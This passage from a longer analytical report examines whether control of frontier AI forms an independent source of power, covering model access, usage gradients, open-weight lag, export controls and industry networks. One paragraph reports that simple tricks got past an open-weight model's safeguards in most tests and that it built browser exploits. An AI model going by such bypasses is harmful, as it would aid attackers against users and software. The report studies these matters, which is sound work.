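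Accounts differ on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access in June or had never had it. The Next Web lists it among the organizations the order cut off. But MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports the European Commission's statement of July 1 that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The Commission is the better source because it was the one waiting for access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had agreed to give it access, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

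The best evidence here that control of AI is independent of wealth and rank comes from the weeks before June 12. The European Central Bank is one of the most powerful financial institutions in the world, but its money and standing did not get it a model that a software nonprofit was already using. Yet there is no sign that Anthropic asked the Europeans for a concession or got one. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also reports that by May 11 OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission access to a similar model. A company gains little leverage by excluding someone if a rival is eager to supply them.

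Approval to use Anthropic's Mythos model matters less now than it did in April. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Fable has safeguards that limit its help with dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. The two versions scored 75.3 and 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks. An organization that Anthropic refuses therefore loses some specialist abilities but keeps nearly everything else. Most buyers are kept out by vetting rather than price, since a small business can afford $8 for a million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $40 for a million output tokens.

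### Everyday use by country

The Economic Index, Anthropic's regular study of how people use Claude, gives the most direct estimate of how access to AI varies with wealth. For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic divided each country's share of a million sampled conversations by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the shares are equal. Israel scored 7, the United States 3.6 and India 0.27. Across countries, 1 percent higher income per head was associated with about 0.7 percent more use.

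That slope predicts use quite well for some countries. Income per head in the United States is about 32 times India's, so the slope predicts that Americans use Claude about 11 times as much as Indians do. The actual ratio was about 13. The slope fails badly for Israel, where income per head is roughly a third lower than in the United States but people used Claude about twice as much. Israel's large technology industry probably explains this, because programmers are among Claude's heaviest users.

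The index covers only Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China or Russia. The slope therefore describes one product in countries where Anthropic has chosen to do business, and is not a reliable estimate of the gradient for AI in general.

In its AI diffusion reports, Microsoft estimates the share of people in each country who used any generative AI product, starting from anonymous data on its own software and adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. For the second half of 2025, it put the world figure at 16.3 percent. The United Arab Emirates led with 64 percent, just ahead of Singapore. The United States, which has most of the computing power and the leading models, ranked 24th with 28.3 percent. Microsoft counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as an engineer who works with one all day, so the American figure may understate how much AI Americans use.

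Microsoft also warned of a widening divide between the richer countries of the global North and the poorer South. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 22.9 to 24.7 percent in the North and from 13.1 to 14.1 percent in the South, which widened the gap from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But people in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI in both periods, so the divide did not change by a proportional measure such as the access gradient.

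Other evidence on trends is mixed. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Fast growth is easier from a low base, but if it continued at that rate, the gap in use between rich and poor countries would narrow quickly. Anthropic, however, found little sign in early 2026 that poorer countries were catching up in their use of Claude. ChatGPT, a free chatbot that people use for homework and letters, may spread faster than Claude, which is popular with programmers.

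Companies can also weaken the link between wealth and access by cutting prices. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, when its standard plan cost $20 in the United States. Here an AI holder is deciding who gets access, but it is also following ordinary business practice, since companies such as Netflix charge less in India too.

### Everyday use by income and education

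Within the United States, use of Claude rises even more steeply with income. In the September 2025 index, states with 1 percent more income per head used Claude 1.8 percent more. But Utah nearly matched Washington, D.C., which had the highest use, and was far ahead of California, which is richer than Utah and home to Anthropic. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that states with low use were catching up fast enough to close the gap in two to five years, though such a short trend is a weak basis for a forecast.

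ChatGPT use varies widely by education. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 American adults in early 2025 and found that 34 percent had ever used ChatGPT. About half of those with a college degree had used it, compared with 18 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. Pew asked only whether people had ever tried it, so the gap in regular use may be larger.

Comparing the current incomes of AI users and non-users can mislead, because AI may already have raised some users' pay. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, avoided this problem by linking a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their past earnings. The study found that existing advantages did affect who adopted ChatGPT. Workers who used it had earned slightly more before it existed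 than others in the same job, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work.

None of these users gained any control over a frontier model. Everyday use matters to the independence hypothesis mostly because it makes users dependent on the companies that control the models. If poorer countries catch up with richer ones in their use of the same few companies' models, access will follow national wealth less closely, but those companies' potential power will grow.

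### Who has moved up and who has been shut out

If access to AI rises steeply with wealth and rank, that fits the capital and amplifier hypotheses. It cannot refute the hypothesis that AI control is an independent source of power, because a new source of power may start among the rich. Wealthy London merchants paid for the East India Company's first voyages. An investigator who looked only at its shareholders in 1610 would have seen ordinary economic power, but the company long afterward had its own army.

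Cases where access to AI departs from existing wealth and rank are more informative. An existing advantage cannot explain why a poor or minor organization gets ahead of a rich one, or why a rich one cannot get access. Both have happened, but most of these cases have another explanation.

| Case | Change | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | From no computers to more computing power than Meta | Investors' money, which expected AI control attracted |
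| Malaysia | Hosts a larger site than any known in China | Other companies' investment |
| Israel | Uses Claude more than richer countries | A large technology industry |
| Linux Foundation | Admitted to Mythos before the European Central Bank | Anthropic's judgment about whose software mattered |
| Germany, Japan and France | From leaders in supercomputing to minor roles in AI | American companies outspent them |
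| EU institutions | Waited months for Mythos | Anthropic's choices at first, then American state authority |

Only the Linux Foundation being given access and the first weeks of the EU's exclusion seem to depend mainly on an AI holder's own decision. Wealth and rank therefore do not fully predict access. The independence hypothesis survives this test, but only narrowly, because the American government overrode Anthropic's choices within ten weeks.

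The programs Anthropic now uses to vet applicants for Mythos could provide a better test. All applicants want the model, so comparing those accepted with those refused would not confuse exclusion with lack of interest. An investigator with the records could check whether revenue or government ties predict admission among applicants whose software is equally critical. If they do not, the investigator could look for applicants that changed something Anthropic cared about, other than their security, shortly before Anthropic admitted them.

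## Whether control of frontier AI lasts or spreads to others

If rivals soon acquire a technique, the people who first controlled it cannot remain a separate group of power holders for long. This is one reason literacy does not count as a source of social power. The test of persistence is whether frontier AI is spreading in the same way, so that ordinary organizations can soon run nearly equal models without becoming AI holders themselves.

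### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the spread of frontier AI as a time lag. They take the best open-weight model's score on a broad set of tests and find the date when a closed model first scored as well.

The latest figures come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before December 3, a lag of about three months. The lag was only 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so a single measurement depends heavily on its date.

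Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

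Governments have tested open-weight models too. CAISI, a US government testing center, judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

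| Source | Date or period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | June 2026 model | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | June 2026 model | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | General | 3 months |

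The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easily one can appear. In June 2026, Dborin took a popular index on which the lag had been shrinking since 2024, extended the line, and found that it would reach zero on December 3. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and barely changed over the whole period.

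Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. All the figures also leave out models that closed developers have not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open model matches it three months after that, the full lag is six months.

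### What a lag of a few months is worth

The faster models improve, the larger the difference in ability that the same lag represents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every 7 months, but the estimate based on more recent models is about 3.5 months.

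Suppose open-weight models lag closed models by *L* months, and the length of the tasks each kind can do doubles every *D* months. Closed models can then do tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. If the best open-weight model can handle 10-hour tasks, the best closed model can handle tasks of 10 × 2^(*L*/*D*) hours.

| Lag | Closed model's task length if it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
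|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 hours | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 18 hours | 33 hours |

If AI progress became twice as fast, open-weight developers could cut their lag from six months to three and still be no closer in what their models can do.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this calculation to METR's data. With a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's line is a good reason not to rely on that projection.

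### How capability spreads

Using a model of a given ability gets cheaper very quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index Report 2025, the lowest price of a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, about 280-fold. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier models within a year.

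The computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the fall at roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a developer four months behind still needs about 70 percent of the original computation. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about one eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training computation. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot may have tuned its model to the tests. But if the figures are even roughly right, Moonshot saved far more computation than general progress in methods would explain.

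Some of the savings come from published research. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek worked out its own method and published it in January 2025 with the weights of its R1 model, 130 days after OpenAI had released an early version of o1. Secrecy gave OpenAI that lead, but then a single rival chose to make its own method available to everyone.

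Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Most leading American labs are based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. In mid-2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, reportedly for very large sums. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model came within three points of the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, but Meta was no longer that close by the end of 2026.

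Another way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 examples made with its R1 model, and one of these models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An AI holder can close such accounts, but whoever collected the answers still has them. It can protect a model completely only by not selling access, which would also mean giving up the revenue and the customers' dependence.

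Downloadable weights are the quickest way for control to spread, because the user does not have to train anything. A bank that downloads them can run and adjust a model that nobody can withdraw, but it does not gain the ability to make the next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. The bank therefore depends on developers continuing to publish weights, which they can stop doing. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, offered its Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a paid service.

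The hacking abilities that Anthropic withheld in April 2026 show how quickly control of frontier AI can spread. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Within five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making an open-weight rival look dangerous, but Epoch AI's own experiment supports their account of the model's abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not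 yet reached users.

### American companies that use Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and effective. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models.

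This adoption is evidence against the independence hypothesis, because Airbnb did not have to become an AI laboratory to use a capable model. The chairs' warning about removal complicates this, since a company that needs years to replace a model depends on it. But Emerson's measure concerns dependence on another party, and Moonshot cannot cut off a company that runs a downloaded copy on its own servers. A publisher might still gain some influence through the next release, or through hidden behaviour in the current one. The three named companies are also weak evidence of how much American work runs on Chinese models.

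Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's revenue to an annual rate of more than $65 billion. They also describe the industry's fear that models will become a commodity, which would ruin the leading laboratories' profits. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November evidently expected customers to keep paying for something better. If those investors are right, the last few months of progress are worth a great deal of money, though the capital hypothesis can explain that advantage taken by itself.

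### What slows the spread

Chips are the most visible obstacle to catching up with the frontier, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but they cannot be the only one. Amazon owns vast numbers of chips, and on December 1 it released Ergo, the best American open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models at its release, while Moonshot, with far less hardware, had been 64 days behind. Amazon's chips did not bring Ergo level with those models, though Amazon may have put less effort into it.

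Unreleased models are harder to assess from outside. OpenAI gave a rare view of one on November 22, when its chief scientist published the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. The post reports each model's log-perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The main figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 40 to 47 percent.

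The best model on the chart is an unreleased one from OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to the other models. On that line, the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up, but they can't show that its lead has widened, because they include no other company. If Moonshot and Anthropic sped up equally, the lag in months would stay the same, although the gap in ability would grow as in the worked example. The measure is also narrow, since all the test text came from OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the sample is small. It also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2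 scored about the same, although they are almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so a company can gain or lose a large lead through training after pretraining without any change in this measure.

A leader might also pull away by using its best models to do AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

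Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on whether control of frontier AI will last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy what it knows if they saw it. Its lead therefore depends partly on secrets, which departing employees can take with them.

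The open-weight lag partly tests whether faster research has widened the lead. If the lag was three months in October 2025, and a leader then doubled its speed while its followers kept to the old one, the lag would not change for the first three months, because the followers would still be reaching levels the leader had passed at the old speed. It would then grow by half a month every month, to about eight and a half months by December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of three months, and the stricter methods give no more than seven. Either the followers have sped up too, or they have gained enough from the leaders' work to keep pace, or the extra lead is in models that nobody outside has seen.

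Faster research may also run into limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back AI research, but still thinks it plausible that the shortage will do so later. In that case, companies with the most chips would gain the most from automated researchers, and the lag could begin to grow.

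### A lead that depends on export controls

Chinese laboratories that could not import Nvidia's best chips have been able to rent them in overseas data centers. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, *The Business Times* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these overseas chips entirely.

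Suppose each new Moonshot model were still two months behind the closed frontier when it came out, and nobody else published a better one between releases. The average lag would be about five months if Moonshot released a model every six months, and about eight if it released one every year. On these assumptions, the American government could add about three months to the AI holders' lead by changing a licensing rule.

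To the extent that an AI holder stays ahead because its government keeps chips from its competitors, it relies on political power, much as a company with a legal monopoly does. The government can relax the rule or threaten to, so a company that needs the protection has a reason not to offend the officials who provide it.

Exclusivity that a government grants or protects can still lead to lasting power. A royal charter of 1600 gave the East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Parliament ended its monopoly of the Indian trade in 1813, but by then the company ruled much of India. If the export controls ended, the leading AI companies would keep their researchers, their data centers and whatever secrets have not leaked, but nobody knows how many months of lead these would give them.

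The new rule makes it possible to find out, because it should slow Chinese developers but not American ones. An investigator can follow both lags through 2027. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best model, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If the Chinese lag grows while the American one stays the same, the state probably caused the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to prevent distillation, and since that would hurt Chinese developers too, the investigator would need to know when each measure took effect. Export controls can have only a limited effect, because even if every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, anyone could still download an American one about six months behind the best.

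### Yesterday's capability and today's best

Whether a six-month lead matters depends on the task. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters only needs one that is good enough. Once an open-weight model can do the job, a better closed model gives its owner no power over the hospital. Mozilla finds that either kind of model will do for tasks shorter than about eight hours. As older capabilities spread, AI holders steadily lose whatever power they had from such work.

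In a contest, having the best model can matter even when older models are excellent. A bank needs to find flaws in its network before attackers do, and it loses if they have a better model. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's selected partners used their early access to Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Users of GLM-5.3 could not exploit the flaws that the partners had repaired before it appeared. A five-month head start can therefore have effects that last after the capability has spread. The same is probably true in war and in AI research, where a leader can use today's model to build the next one.

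Power over other organizations is thus more likely to come from having the best current model than from any particular ability. Naval history has a similar case. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany launched a comparable ship two years later, but Britain stayed ahead at sea because it kept building more ships. AI holders likewise lose exclusive possession of each capability within months and keep their position only by producing new ones. A bank that wants to match them on the day a new model appears would have to become an AI laboratory, as the independence hypothesis predicts.

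The capital hypothesis can also explain such a lead. TSMC has made the world's most advanced chips for years, while Intel and Samsung have spent tens of billions of dollars trying to catch up, yet few people would call TSMC's position a new source of social power. The independence hypothesis requires lasting exclusivity, but that exclusivity does not distinguish AI control from an unusually secure business.

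No single company has the frontier to itself, either. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Google close behind. A government that needs today's best model can usually get one nearly as good from a rival company, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. Almost nobody else can match the three companies' models, but a threat to withhold them would be much stronger if all three companies made it at once.

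## Whether AI holders form networks across states, markets and churches

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could jointly threaten a government only if they could organize among themselves. The test of reach is whether AI holders have ties of their own, or only those they get through investors, customers and governments.

Mann's theory makes networks across states, markets and churches a test because he sees no reason why people should meet all their needs with the same group. *Interstitial Emergence* lists making a living, finding meaning, self-defence and settling disputes among these needs. People meet each one with different partners, so their networks cover different people and places. *Ideology transcendent* (Mann, 2012) describes the classic case, Christianity, as spreading through all the major classes of the later Roman Empire. By 1200, bishops in Hungary and England answered to the same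 pope while serving different kings, and nobody could have worked out that pattern from a map of trade routes or royal borders.

Mann observes that economic organizations control a specialized function and extend it across borders wherever they find demand. A company that sells AI in a hundred countries therefore has the same reach as any successful exporter, and a long list of foreign customers does not show that AI holders form networks across states, markets and churches.

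A new pattern of ties among AI holders would be stronger evidence that AI control is an independent source of power than ties matching existing borders would be against it. Mann expects networks to converge as people settle them into institutions. He still counts military power as a separate source, although a modern army's chain of command largely coincides with its state.

### Two measures

Sociologists use the E-I index to measure whether ties stay inside groups. *The E-I index uncovered* defines it as the number of ties between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total number of ties. It runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to 1, when every tie is external. With 30 external and 20 internal ties, the index is (30 − 20) ÷ 50, or 0.2.

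That score, which looks slightly outward, is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. Suppose ten AI holders belong to a field of 100 organizations. They could form 45 ties among themselves and 900 with the other 90 organizations, so if ties formed at random, the score would be about (900 − 45) ÷ 945, or 0.90. A score of 0.2 would mean that the ten deal with one another far more than they would by chance.

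*Krackhardt's EI-index* contains a real example, with 71 people in three offices. The smallest office has four people, with 34 ties to other offices and 8 within their own, which gives an EI index of 0.62. Because 67 of each person's 70 colleagues work in other offices, random ties would give about 0.91. So even this office, despite its many outside ties, has more internal ties than chance would suggest.

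An investigator can group organizations by country, owner or religion. If AI control creates its own network, AI ties should link different groups more often than the same organizations' trade and investment ties do. The 11 partners that Anthropic first named for its Mythos model were all American, so none of those ties crosses a national border and the score by country is −1. The partners it added in June came from more than 15 countries, but nobody can recalculate the score without a full list.

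Betweenness measures how often an organization lies on the shortest path between two others. If several paths are equally short, each counts as a fraction. If anything passes between the others, an organization with high betweenness may be able to shape or block it.

### Who owns shares in whom

Investment ties among the leading American companies are easy to map. By March 2026, five large investors each had a stake in at least two of three rival developers.

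| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, through SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every pair of rivals shares at least two investors. Anthropic has the highest betweenness among the eight organizations. It lies on the shortest path between 7.7 of the 21 pairs of other organizations, counting a fraction when a pair has several equally short paths. The figure is 3.6 for OpenAI, 2.2 each for Nvidia and MGX, and less than 2 for each of the rest.

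Anthropic scores highest because it took money from all five investors. Its score does not show that it acts as an intermediary, since Microsoft and Google do not need Anthropic to reach each other and have no obvious exchanges through it. Nvidia and MGX are better placed to learn what several rivals are doing, and neither has a model that competes with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

AI control attracted these investors, but money is now the main reason they stay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, puts commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Both figures are rough, and Anthropic's is more than three times the minimum it must pay its three cloud suppliers, so it probably includes less binding promises. State authority also matters, because Abu Dhabi needs American permission to import the most advanced chips, which gives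 its state fund a political reason to invest in American companies.

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) interprets the whole AI industry as a network of wealth and elites. It observes that the big cloud companies used to keep their suppliers and customers at arm's length, but now partner with, invest in or buy companies at every stage of AI production. It borrows the sociologist Manuel Castells's idea that the greatest power in an information society belongs to "programmers", who set a network's goals, and "switchers", who connect it to other networks.

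Vertesi and colleagues treat arguments about what AI is and can do as "decoys" that distract critics from money and elites. This account fits the investment data well, but it sets capability aside from the start. It therefore cannot show whether capability gives anyone power, so it cannot be used to decide between the capital and independence hypotheses.

### People who change employers

Researchers often move between rival laboratories. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines about six months later. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Both companies paid extremely well, so pay alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But OpenAI was also much larger, so it had more people to lose.

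People also move between laboratories, government and the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board a year earlier. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) identifies him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

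Older industries have at least as many such ties to government. Rex Tillerson went straight from running ExxonMobil to running the State Department, and Robert Rubin and Henry Paulson both led Goldman Sachs before they led the Treasury. The US Government Accountability Office found that 14 large defence contractors employed more than 1,700 recently departed Pentagon officials in 2019. Without a comparable count for AI companies, a few famous examples are not enough to show that these companies' ties to government are unusual.

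Moves in the opposite direction, from AI laboratories to government, fit the independence hypothesis a little better. Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI working on keeping models under human control, later joined the US AI Safety Institute. The UK AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Both governments wanted experience that few people could have gained outside the leading laboratories. But companies no longer control what such people know after they leave, so hiring them makes a government less dependent on AI holders.

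### Rules that rivals make together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share research on safety. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Amazon's own models have never led the field, so membership seems to depend on a company's size as well as its control of AI.

Some cooperation between AI companies is harder to attribute to financial motives. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, although each risked being embarrassed by a direct competitor.

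They went further in late 2026, starting with the pretraining record that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and arguing that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki wanted these limits to use perplexity, the measure in that record.

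Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve "in kind" and offered to work on shared measures. But he also pointed out that pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became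 much more capable.

This exchange is the best evidence that AI control can sustain a tie between companies by itself, because neither company paid the other and no law required either to publish. Money could not have replaced that control, since even a bank with ten times Anthropic's money has no loss curve to publish and no frontier training run to stop.

So far, however, they have exchanged only information. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common rules. It says that pausing its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost", which would have been smaller if its rivals had paused too.

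Agreements among AI holders to limit capabilities can be compared with OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. Its members began setting formal production quotas in 1982, and only a country that exports oil can join. Money explains OPEC well, because lower output raises the price that every member receives. Capability limits could work the same way if they fixed the current ranking and kept newcomers out. If the leaders gave up revenue while weaker rivals caught up, their agreement would be harder to explain with the capital hypothesis.

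The laboratories also want governments to help enforce the rules. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the American government in July to help build tools for pacing AI, though Constantin gives the number as 1,134. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder. AI holders have no way to discipline one another comparable to the medieval Church's courts and its power to excommunicate a king, so an agreement among them would probably depend on political power.

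### Contacts with churches

In February 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, followed by representatives of several Asian religions in 2024. Neither Microsoft nor IBM had a model like ChatGPT in 2020, so a company evidently did not need AI control to be invited to sign.

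Contacts with the frontier laboratories are more recent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent people to a conference on AI in Rome and the Vatican in June 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document setting out Claude's values, in which it thanks a Vatican bishop, Paul Tighe, among the outside readers. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical about AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke at its presentation.

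Anthropic let a bishop comment on Claude's values, which gave him a small say in how the model behaves towards everyone who uses it. Only an AI holder has that kind of say to share. But there is no sign that the Vatican needed Anthropic's model. Anthropic had more to gain, because a church can lend moral standing to a company that many people distrust. Catholic theologians had already supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. In Mann's terms, the power involved in these contacts is mostly ideological, and it belongs to the Church.

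Pope Leo XIV has said he took his name partly from Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution with an 1891 encyclical on workers. Papal attention to a technology therefore does not show that its owners have a new kind of power. It would be better evidence if a church softened its criticism of an AI company because the church's hospitals and schools could not work without the company's model.

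### The border between American and Chinese laboratories

American and Chinese AI holders have far fewer ties to each other in peacetime than the medieval Church kept across kingdoms at war.

| Tie | Does it cross the border? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Rarely | The US has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025; China ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo its purchase of the start-up Manus |
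| Access to closed models | Little from the American side | Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership since September 2025 |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Developers publish them for anyone to use |
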